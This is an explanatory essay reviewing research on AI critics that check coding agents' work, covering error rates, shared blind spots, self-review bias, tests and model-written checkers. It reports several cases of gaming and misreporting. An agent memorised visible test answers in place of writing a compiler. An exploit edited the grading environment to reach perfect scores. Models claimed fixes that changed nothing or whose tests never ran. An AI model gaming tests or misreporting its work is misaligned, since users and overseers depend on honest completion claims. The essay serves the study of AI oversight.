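If a missed bug would instead take ten hours to deal with, the break-even chance falls to about 2.5%, and flags that are right 14% of the time are well worth reading. A team could sensibly set the critic to flag possible bugs more readily in code that handles payments than in a script someone will run once. Some correct flags may not be worth raising, such as OpenAI's example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

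The rule covers only the comments a critic makes, so it does not penalize missed bugs. A reviewer that follows it will leave out many faults it is unsure about. A clean review is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### Error rates that change with the agent

Li found that a critic's recall and false-alarm rate change as the author model improves, although the table assumed they stay the same. GPT-6 Sol approved 2% of the faulty patches from one agent and 69% of those from another, and the other judges varied even more. On the same tasks, judges approved 21 to 26 percentage points more of the failed patches from the more successful half of the agents than from the less successful half. They also approved more of the stronger agents' sound patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling good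 work from bad when the agents were stronger. Eight configurations of another harness, OpenHands, showed the same pattern on the same 250 tasks.

A persuasive closing message can't be the cause, because the judges in the main experiment saw only the patch. Li also ran a randomised test that added the agent's final message for some patches, and this changed the approval rate for failed patches by at most 1.5 points in either direction. That is a little surprising given Advani's finding that judges trust confident agents, although Li's judges could also see the patch. Perhaps stronger agents write failed patches that look more like real solutions, but Li's data are not enough to tell.

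False acceptances were also concentrated on the hard tasks, where a user most needs the check. The judges approved far fewer failed patches on tasks that most other agents had solved.

A pass on a stronger author's work is therefore worth somewhat less than the table's formula suggests. If moving to the stronger author reduced the critic's recall from 0.6 to 0.4 and its false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.1, a pass would multiply the odds that the work is sound by 1.5 instead of 2. Flags would become slightly more reliable, but only 17% of them would be right, because faults would still be rare.

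The shift also undermines a common way of correcting for a critic's mistakes. Suppose a team knows that its critic approves 80% of the old agent's sound patches and 40% of its faulty ones. If the critic approves 68% of all the patches, the team can calculate that the share of sound patches is (0.68 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.70, or 70%.

Now suppose the team upgrades to an agent that is right 75% of the time, but the critic approves 50% of its faulty patches. The critic then approves 72.5% of all patches. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate is (0.725 − 0.40) / 0.40, or about 81%. The team would think the new agent was 11 points better than the old one, when the real improvement was 5 points. The uncorrected approval rate rose by 4.5 points, which is close to the true figure.

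The division magnifies any change in the critic's behaviour, and Li found that this effect is larger with real judges than in this example. Across 20 pairs of old and new agent versions and three judges, the average error in the estimated improvement was 3.8 points without the correction and 19.5 points with it. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

Even uncorrected judgements can mislead when two versions are close. On the tests, a high-effort setup of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 0.4 points worse than its predecessor, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol rated it 8.0 and 9.6 points better, and both intervals excluded zero.

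Li is the only author of this preprint, and GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped with much of the analysis and writing. The results also depend on test outcomes that GPT-5.5 sometimes disputed. But adjusting for those disputes barely changed the link between an agent's success rate and how often judges approved its failed patches.

Li recommends running tests or getting an expert review on a random sample of tasks for the old and new versions, with roughly 40 tasks as a minimum. Rechecking the critic on stored old patches is not a substitute, because it would detect a change in the critic but not in the kinds of mistakes the new agent makes.

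## Same model or different model as checker

A critic is useful when it finds faults the author model overlooked, so it matters whether the two overlook the same things. A critic is independent of an author model if it misses that model's faults no more often than it misses faults in general. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats independence as a property of a pair, because a critic can be independent of one author model but share the weaknesses of another.

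Even unrelated models can fail together, because some tasks are hard for both. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy and half are hard. The author model gets 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones wrong, or 30% overall. The critic misses 10% of the faults in easy tasks and 70% of those in hard tasks, an average of 40%. If the critic's misses had no connection with the author's errors, 30% × 40% = 12% of the work would be faulty and approved. But most of the faults are in the hard tasks, where the critic is at its worst, so the true share is

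0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 19.5%.

The critic misses 65% of this author's faults instead of 40%. Ghanem gives the general formula, which builds on older work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee:

chance that work is faulty and approved = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the author's fault rate and the critic's miss rate rise and fall together. Here it is 7.5 percentage points.

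Ghanem proposes measuring independence by dividing the critic's miss rate on the author model's own faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the example gives 65 / 40, or about 1.6. A high ratio shows that the two models fail together but not why. In the example, the whole effect comes from hard tasks, so switching to another critic that also struggles on those tasks would not help.

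### A precedent from 1986

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

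Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening of 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

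Voting still helped, though shared failures reduced the benefit. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three voting programs failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Shared failures could be a bigger problem for a critic, because it reads the author's solution before judging it, while each program computed its answer separately.

### What a second critic adds

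Suppose two critics each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, 40% × 40% = 16% of faults get past both. If the second critic misses 70% of what the first one missed, 40% × 70% = 28% get past both. The second critic then raises recall by 12 percentage points instead of 24.

A second critic also raises the false alarm rate if the harness blocks work whenever either critic objects. If two critics each independently flag 20% of sound work, together they flag 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of it. The table applies these rates to 1,000 completion claims from an author model that is right 95% of the time.

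| | One critic | Two critics, independent misses | Two critics, shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work passed, of 50 | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Sound work flagged, of 950 | 190 | 342 | 342 |
| Chance that flagged work is faulty | 14% | 11% | 10% |

The team deals with about 13 extra false alarms for each extra fault it catches if the critics miss faults independently, and about 25 if they tend to miss the same ones. Both numbers would be lower if the critics also tended to raise the same false alarms.

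The harness could instead block work only when both critics object. If the critics were fully independent, this would flag 4% of the sound work, and 32% of the flags would be right. But it would let through 32 of the 50 faults, more than a single critic would.

### Where independence can come from

A team can make a checker more independent in several ways, each of which leaves something in common with the author model.

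| Change | What the checker still shares | Possible effect on the booking function |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | All its training | It no longer sees the author's reasoning, but may misread the request in the same way |
| Different model | Some training data, and the request | It may know that most booking systems allow back-to-back bookings, or make the same slip |
| Different information | Its training, if the model is the same | It reads the user's sentence about back-to-back bookings instead of the agent's summary |
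| Different kind of evidence | The specification behind the check | It runs the function on 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 and gets "clash" |

Experiments often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to say which one helped.

### The argument against self-checking

The argument against letting a model check its own work is that the checker has the same training as the author model, that the same training produces the same blind spots, and that a shared blind spot leads the checker to pass faulty work. If all three premises held completely, a self-check would miss exactly the faults that the author model couldn't see.

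When the same model writes and checks the code, the coder and checker have the same training by definition. Models from different companies also have partly the same training. Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, tools and prompts, verification method, and the standard used for the check. Switching to another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but both companies have probably trained on much of the same public code.

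There is some evidence that the choice between the same model and a different one matters. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A checker from another company probably shares fewer errors with the coding model, but how many fewer has to be measured for each pair.

### Do models accept their own errors?

The strongest evidence of shared blind spots comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

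All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Even when a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. For the booking function, this would be like asking the author model to write the function again in a new session and getting "less than or equal" a second time.

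The size of the effect may not carry over to code. These models are much weaker than current coding agents, and the researchers found that models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones. A model can also test a program by running it, which it can't do with an X-ray. The researchers also found that a fresh session with the author's identity hidden does not remove the bias, and that finding could carry over.

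In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, which they call verifier gain. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own.

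Part of the advantage of checking across families could come from verifier gain being larger when the author model is weaker. In the earlier example, the gain from the same critic was 12 points for the weaker author but only about 2 for the stronger one. A strong model therefore has less room to improve the result when it checks itself than when it checks a mixture that includes weaker models. The link between similarity and false acceptance is harder to explain this way, because false acceptance counts only wrong answers.

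Lu and colleagues also suggest that some newer models gain little from checking their own answers afterward because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. Coding agents also test and reread their work, so they could well gain little from a further self-check too.

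None of the nine benchmarks involved programming. Code is more like the mathematical and logical tasks, where checking helped most, than like factual questions, but checking code also involves interpreting requests such as "one booking may start at the moment another ends". The models were open-weight ones from 2025 or earlier, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

### Do shared blind spots lead to a pass?

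A model can often find its own mistakes on a second look. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, and each model then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

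| Author model | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own faulty drafts, so most of their faults were not blind spots. Claude fixed 79% of them, which suggests that a different reviewer helped, but Claude was also the stronger model on these problems. On Claude's drafts, the two reviewers fixed the same number of faults, but GPT-5.5 did worse overall because it broke 13 correct programs, which is equivalent to acting on unchecked false alarms.

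The results therefore support choosing a better reviewer more clearly than choosing a different model. Claude alone solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. The sample is small, especially the ten faulty Claude drafts, and the direct comparison between the two cross-company orders was not statistically significant. OpenAI also found that its reviewer remained useful on code from Codex. This is evidence against a total blind spot, although the rate of code changes was somewhat lower.

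Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, got much worse results with newer models. They had agents work through series of 20 requests on real Python projects and used hidden tests to find wrong implementations that the agents had submitted as complete. For each of ten author models, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one.

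The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average. They approved the correct version and rejected the wrong one in 4% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the reviewer. For every reviewer, recall minus the false-alarm rate was at most 0.15, compared with 0.4 for the hypothetical critic in the worked example.

The reviewers differed mainly in strictness. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A team that has GPT-6 Astra check Claude's work would get more objections, but most of the extra objections would come from its strictness rather than from better judgment.

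These faults are probably harder to see than most, because they had already got past an agent that could write and run its own tests. That may explain why the Claude models missed so many here, while Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs in CRBugBench. The reviewers here also had to accept or reject the work, whereas the critics in CRBugBench listed findings. Models wrote the specifications, and although three other models audited them, some rejected code may have failed a test because the specification was unclear.

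The results also fit the idea that some tasks are hard for every model. On their first attempts, all ten models completed the same 16% of the series, and none completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of series in either group would have been less than one.

A model that accepts its own work can do more damage in training than in a single review. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained small code models on their own output. When a model also decided which of its programs to keep, its approval scores rose over time while its results on programming benchmarks fell. Fixed checks, such as whether the code compiles, did not drift in this way, but they did not stop the decline. A coding agent doesn't retrain itself after each task, so this result is only indirectly relevant to verification passes.

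### One review from each model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct experiment on combining reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each of these 30 artifacts, 150 in all, in separate sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the artifacts under ten conditions, in 900 sessions. A program matched their findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

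The main comparison gave each method two reviews. The first two rows of the table cover all 30 artifacts, and the last two leave out one artifact because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

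The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0. Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only about 4 points, and the interval of −2.1 to 10.3 includes zero. So the experiment can't show whether the mixed pair beat two Claude reviews because it used different models or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer.

GPT-5.4's misses overlapped with Claude's. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors but 69% of those Claude missed, so the pair found fewer errors than two independent reviewers with the same recall would have. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

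The main result is also less relevant to code because two thirds of the artifacts were not code. On the code, the single Claude review had the highest F1 score, which balances precision and recall, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 led 42.1% to 24.5%. Song did not calculate uncertainty for these smaller groups.

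A different model can also raise false alarms that come from its own training. Song classified 9.4% of the other models' false alarms as this kind, and in most of these the model said that a real feature or tool did not exist. He classified them by keyword and did not check the results by hand.

There are other reasons for caution. Song is the only author, and he could not check the Claude records against raw output because another session had copied them into files. He excluded one run after finding that most of its text appeared in the script that had written the files. The artifacts were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the keyword matching may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude found anywhere from 29 to 56 errors in a single run. Across the combinations of runs, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two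 Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The headline figures are the top of both ranges.

The most important limitation for the argument about blind spots is that Claude inserted the errors deliberately. It might notice errors of that kind, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether models overlook the mistakes they make naturally.

### Fresh sessions and repeated reviews

Moving the review to a fresh session made little difference in Song's experiment. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had produced the artifact, not a significant difference. The errors it found in the two settings overlapped about as much as those from repeated reviews in the same setting. Claude also did not see the original request in the fresh session, so the comparison changed two things.

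Fresh sessions might matter more for coding agents, which can work for hours and build up a long record full of their own assumptions. Song's artifacts were short, so the model had less earlier work that could bias its check. A fresh session also uses few resources, so even a small benefit could justify it.

When Song asked Claude to review the code again in the same conversation, its F1 score fell to 21.7%. This was the only one of nine comparisons with the fresh session that was statistically significant. An earlier preprint by Song reported that repeated rounds produced 62% more false alarms without better recall. But the prompt told Claude to focus on what it had not already mentioned, so its second review may have left out correct findings from the first, which would lower the second score. In CR-Bench-v2, a second look usually helped models find more known defects. These results don't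 show that a second review always hurts, but they are a good reason not to count it as an independent check.

### Making a self-check more selective

Jin and colleagues improved same-model checking by changing what they asked the model. After a model accepted an answer, it answered the original question again without seeing the first answer. If the two answers differed, the model identified the smallest visible feature that would distinguish them. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule used its observation to decide whether to keep the acceptance. In their initial test, this reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

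The same idea applies easily to the booking function. A version with "less than" and a version with "less than or equal" give different results only when one booking starts exactly as another ends. The checker can run that case and compare the result with the user's sentence, without deciding whether the code looks right.

A checker can test a function by having a model write a second version and running both on inputs where their answers differ. This works only if the second version differs from the first. If the same model writes both, it may repeat its own misreading of the task, leaving no disagreement to test. A different model could therefore be useful here even if it is no better as a reviewer.

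## Running tests compared with reading the code

Running two versions of the booking function on the time slots 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Deciding that requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result, and an error in the oracle can make the test misleading.

### What a passing test establishes

A test's outcome depends on its input and on the program's state, meaning everything else that can affect the result, such as the bookings already in the database. A pass shows that the program gave the expected output for that input when it started from that state. Whether the pass is also evidence that the program does what the user asked depends on where the expected output came from.

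Suppose the author model adds a third test to its faulty function, for bookings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11.

| Source of the expected answer | Expected answer | Result on the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Running the function and recording its answer | clash | pass |
| The author model's misreading of the request | clash | pass |
| An older version that used "less than" | no clash | fail |
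| The user's sentence about back-to-back bookings | no clash | fail |

If a test's expected result comes from the code being tested, the test repeats any mistake in the code. Such tests are still useful because they fail if a later change accidentally alters the behaviour. An older version of the code is a good source of expected results only for behaviour that the user did not ask to change.

Deliberately breaking the code can show what a set of tests detects. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* gives the example of a refund feature in which refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. If someone deletes the approval check and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule. The booking agent's two tests give the same results whether the code uses "less than" or "less than or equal", so they don't check the boundary.

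### Whether only execution can verify code

The argument for running code is that a completion claim is mostly a claim about what a program does. Running the code shows what it does, whereas someone reading it can only predict this and is sometimes wrong. By this argument, only running the code can verify the claim.

A model that predicts what code will do by reading it can be wrong. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two Django patches that were supposed to print years before 1000 with two digits. One patch passed the year to a function called `format` and kept the last two characters. A model that compared the patches concluded that they did the same thing, because Python's built-in `format` turns 476 into "0476". But the Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. Running the patch once on a date in the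 year 476 would have shown this.

Running code shows what it does, but that isn't enough to verify that it is correct. Each run covers only one input. For example, someone reading a booking function might notice a "less than or equal" comparison that makes it wrong for every pair of back-to-back bookings. A tester would miss the bug without trying such a pair. Someone also has to read the request to know what the output should be.

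Some faults rarely show up when tests run, such as a double booking that happens only when two requests arrive almost together. Some requirements also have little to do with how the code behaves, which is one reason a maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test.

Running a program gives the best evidence of what it did in a particular case, but it doesn't show which cases matter or what the right answers are. Careful reading could have avoided the Django mistake, since a more careful reader found the second "format" by searching the file for its definition.

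### Wrong code that passes its tests

Wrong patches to established projects can pass their tests, just as the booking function did. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to redo 212 small changes, including bug fixes and new features, that developers had made to eight open-source C projects. Each model got the file, the function's name and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers ran the projects' tests where they could. Two PhD students then compared every patch with the developer's version and traced its behavior on inputs that should trigger the bug.

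GPT-4o's patches passed in 124 of the 143 cases where the tests could run. But in the seven projects that had tests, the students judged only 60 of its patches correct. These counts imply that at least 64 of the 124 passing patches, slightly more than half, were wrong. In the video tool FFmpeg, all 56 test runs passed, but only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 patches were correct.

Existing tests can miss a failed fix mainly because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing tests presumably passed while the bug was there, so they also pass when a patch does nothing about it. Eight of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches changed nothing. In a library of data structures, GPT-4o returned three functions unchanged and confidently stated that it had fixed the problem.

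GPT-4o is an old model and could not run anything in this experiment, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. The gaps in the projects' tests don't depend on the model, though, and would also let through wrong patches from current agents.

A test written specifically for a fix can also fail to check the behavior that the fix was meant to correct. Gao examined a repair to Django's message-printing code. Programs often hold output briefly and send it in batches, and "flushing" sends it immediately. Before the repair, Django's flush operation did nothing. The official test for the fix writes "Working...", flushes, writes "OK", and checks only that the underlying output received a flush at some point, not that the flush came before "OK".

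The small model Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write flush automatically but did not fix the flush operation itself. The patch passed the official test because the writes before and after the flush call triggered the flush that the test checked for. Gao then wrote a stricter check that clears the record of earlier flushes just before calling the operation, and the patch failed it. The patch also introduced a new bug, a crash on outputs that accept text but have no flush operation. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, wrote a correct repair, which passed the official test too.

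In another of Gao's cases, the agent's edit broke code that the test runner needed to start, so the tests could not run. The agent claimed a fix anyway. A verification pass should therefore confirm that the tests ran and that none failed. Gao studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks with two small models and does not estimate how common either problem is.

Wrong code can also pass because an agent has fitted it to the tests. According to Republic World, a 2026 benchmark called SpecBench gave agents 30 systems programming tasks, with some tests visible and others held out. Agents could score highly on the visible tests while failing held-out ones that combined several features. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

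This account is second-hand, comes from an article that promotes AI testing, and gives no overall failure rates. The example is still useful because the visible tests made the program look nearly finished, while a critic that read the code would probably have noticed at once that it contained no compiler. A critic that writes new tests from the request would also catch this, because the program's table has no answers for inputs the agent never saw.

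### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, usually because they require something the task did not specify. A hidden test that passes only when the booking function returns "clash" will fail a correct version that returns "true".

Faulty tests have been a serious problem in the benchmarks that most studies of critics rely on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) summarise the history of SWE-bench in *Veritas*. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A year later, researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, was similarly released, audited by outsiders and repaired.

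The program that runs the tests and reads the results can be faulty too. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of confirmed defects. In 35 of the dropped tasks, which came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. In three SWE-bench tasks, the grader gave full credit to an empty test report, so an attempt that changed nothing could pass.

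Zhang and colleagues also cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The graders ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify and accepted whatever results they produced. A verification pass has the same weakness if it runs the project's tests on the computer where the author model worked. Running the tests in a clean copy, with test files the author model cannot edit, removes much of the risk.

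### How well reading predicts test results

Despite these faults, test results are the usual standard for measuring how well a model can judge code by reading it. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches that an agent had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 100 that passed the official tests. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each patch would get the same test results as the known correct fix, without letting the models run the project's code.

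| What the judge did | Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the tests | Opus 4.5 agreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the full files that the patches changed | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the repository freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored the repository and filled in a template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. A program that only measured the similarity between the two patches' text scored 73%, though the researchers had chosen its cut-off using the same 200 patches.

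The template required the judge to state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test through both patches, and say whether each would pass and why. If the judge thought the patches differed, it had to name a test that would show the difference. For the booking function, it would have to follow the test for 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 through both comparisons instead of just saying the logic looks right.

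Free exploration did not reduce Opus's mistakes, but the template cut them from 26 to 14 in 200. The template also nearly doubled the number of steps, from about 20 to 38. In a harder test, with 170 pairs of patches chosen to include many that looked alike but behaved differently, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%.

The remaining mistakes were of three kinds. The judge assumed what a function did without following it to the end, guessed how an outside library behaved from a function's name, or noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. Running the tests would have settled all of these.

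The 93% is much better than a user could expect from a verification pass. These judges had the correct fix and could read the tests, so they only had to predict whether those tests would pass on alternative patches. Li's judges saw just the problem and the patch, and the best one's error rates imply about 69% accuracy on an equal mix of sound and faulty patches. The models and patches were different, but the missing reference fix probably explains a good part of the gap. Agreement with the tests is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a judge that correctly predicts a faulty test's wrong result is wrong about the code.

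### Inspecting the result with a program

Programs that inspect the final result have also done better than a model that looks at it. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as editing a spreadsheet, and wrote programs that checked each outcome by reading saved files, settings and databases directly. They compared these programs with a model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps that mattered, and judged the screenshots from those steps.

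On 120 completed tasks, the programs' verdicts matched those of human judges 113 times, and the model's matched 95 times. Many important errors were tiny on the screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. This looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can easily detect it.

The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program could check. They left out 17 tasks with requirements such as an arrow visibly connecting two boxes in a diagram. The tasks compared were also not coding patches, and a critic that can read code gets more precise information than one looking at screenshots.

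The checking programs needed repairs to reach this accuracy. The researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of them. An automated procedure fixed 68 of the 76. The programs' agreement with people on the 120 tasks rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, so before the repairs they were only about six points ahead of the model. Although the model was less accurate overall, the researchers found the programs' bugs by comparing the two sets of verdicts.

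### A critic that has to break the program

A critic can read code to guess where a fault is, then run the code to prove it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called ARBITER to do this for programming contest problems. ARBITER receives the problem and one program, and it can write and run its own tests, but it has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If the verdict is that the program gives wrong answers, crashes or runs too slowly, ARBITER must also supply a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. A separate system checks that the problem allows this input, then runs the program on it and uses a correct solution to judge the result.

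Rewarding only correct verdicts didn't work. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by guessing "faulty", and it nearly stopped running tests, going from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to fewer than one. Its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Deng and colleagues therefore divided the point for rejecting a faulty program into parts: 0.05 for the verdict, 0.05 if the script ran, 0.10 if it produced a legal input, 0.75 if it broke the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Approving a correct program earned the full point.

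Training raised the share of faulty programs that the model could break from 40.6% to 62.7%. Deng and colleagues also tested it on 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, two thirds of which were faulty. Training raised the accuracy of its verdicts there from 71.4%, only slightly above the two thirds it would have scored by rejecting every program, to 87.4%. ARBITER also broke about half of 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. So this kind of critic can find faults that a reasonable set of tests has missed.

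Being able to run code helped a lot. Before any training, the same model broke 16.1% of the faulty programs by reading alone and 40.6% with tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 31.3% to 57.8%. A model that reads code well can make up for not running it, though. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of the programs in a single pass without running anything, although the judging system still had to run its inputs to confirm that they worked.

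The main benefit for a user who has to act on the verdict is that a complaint comes with something to check. A critic of the booking function would have to submit the pair 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 with the answer "clash", which the user could compare with the original request in a few seconds. The false complaint about the order of the bookings would never reach the user, because no input would demonstrate it.

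An approval is weaker evidence, because failing to find a breaking input doesn't prove there is none. Deng and colleagues tried penalising wrong approvals during training. On the harder contest problems, the share of approvals that were right rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the model approved only 62.9% of correct programs, down from 76.7%. They left the penalty out of the final model.

Contest problems also suit this method unusually well. They define every legal input and how to judge every output, and the organisers have a correct solution to compare against. An ordinary user has none of these, so the critic has to work out the expected answer from the request. If it misreads the request, it can report a fault that doesn't exist and support the report with a real input and output.

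### Models that write the checker

A model can also write a program that checks whether any given attempt at the task is correct. This is harder than solving the task, because the program has to accept every correct solution, not just one.

Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks. Of these tasks, 47 were real bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and most of the rest were simulated customer service, personal apps and single tool calls. Each model got the instructions and environment that an agent would get. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 attempts that the models had never seen, including alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat.

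The 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of the faulty attempts but accepted only 21% to 70% of the sound ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%. On the bug fixes, the models accepted an average of 40.2% of the sound patches.

If these rates carried over to a coding model that is right 95% of the time, work that passed one of Astra's checkers would be about 99.6% likely to be sound, but only about 13% of the checker's rejections would be right, counting crashes as rejections. The 99.6% is probably optimistic, because some of the faulty attempts in the benchmark were easy to reject, such as those that did nothing.

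In the detailed records, which cover nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false alarms came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task, right or wrong. Yin and colleagues also read 16 faulty checkers written by Astra, taken from a separate set of records, and found conditions that the tasks had not set. One checker was meant to confirm that a customer service agent had handled three office items, but its list of office products left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine correct attempts.

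Astra had tested its checkers before submitting them, but in half of the 16 cases the tests relied on the same assumption as the checker. For one Django bug, the checker rejected any patch that edited certain source files, and Astra tested it only with a patch to a different file. The booking agent made the same mistake when it tested only cases that its function got right. In the other eight cases, Astra submitted a checker that had never fully accepted any solution, and admitted this in its final message.

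More reasoning effort barely changed Astra's overall score. Yin and colleagues suggest testing each checker on at least two correct solutions that differ in some way the task allows, though they have not measured whether this helps.

Veritas tries to prevent these errors by adding three things to the harness of a coding agent that writes checkers. The first is a list of the evidence the checker will be able to read, so that the agent doesn't write checks that depend on anything else. The second is a library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated, from fields such as finance, law and airline service. The third is a set of nine short principles, such as judging outcomes instead of implementation details and accepting correct work that looks different from the expected solution.

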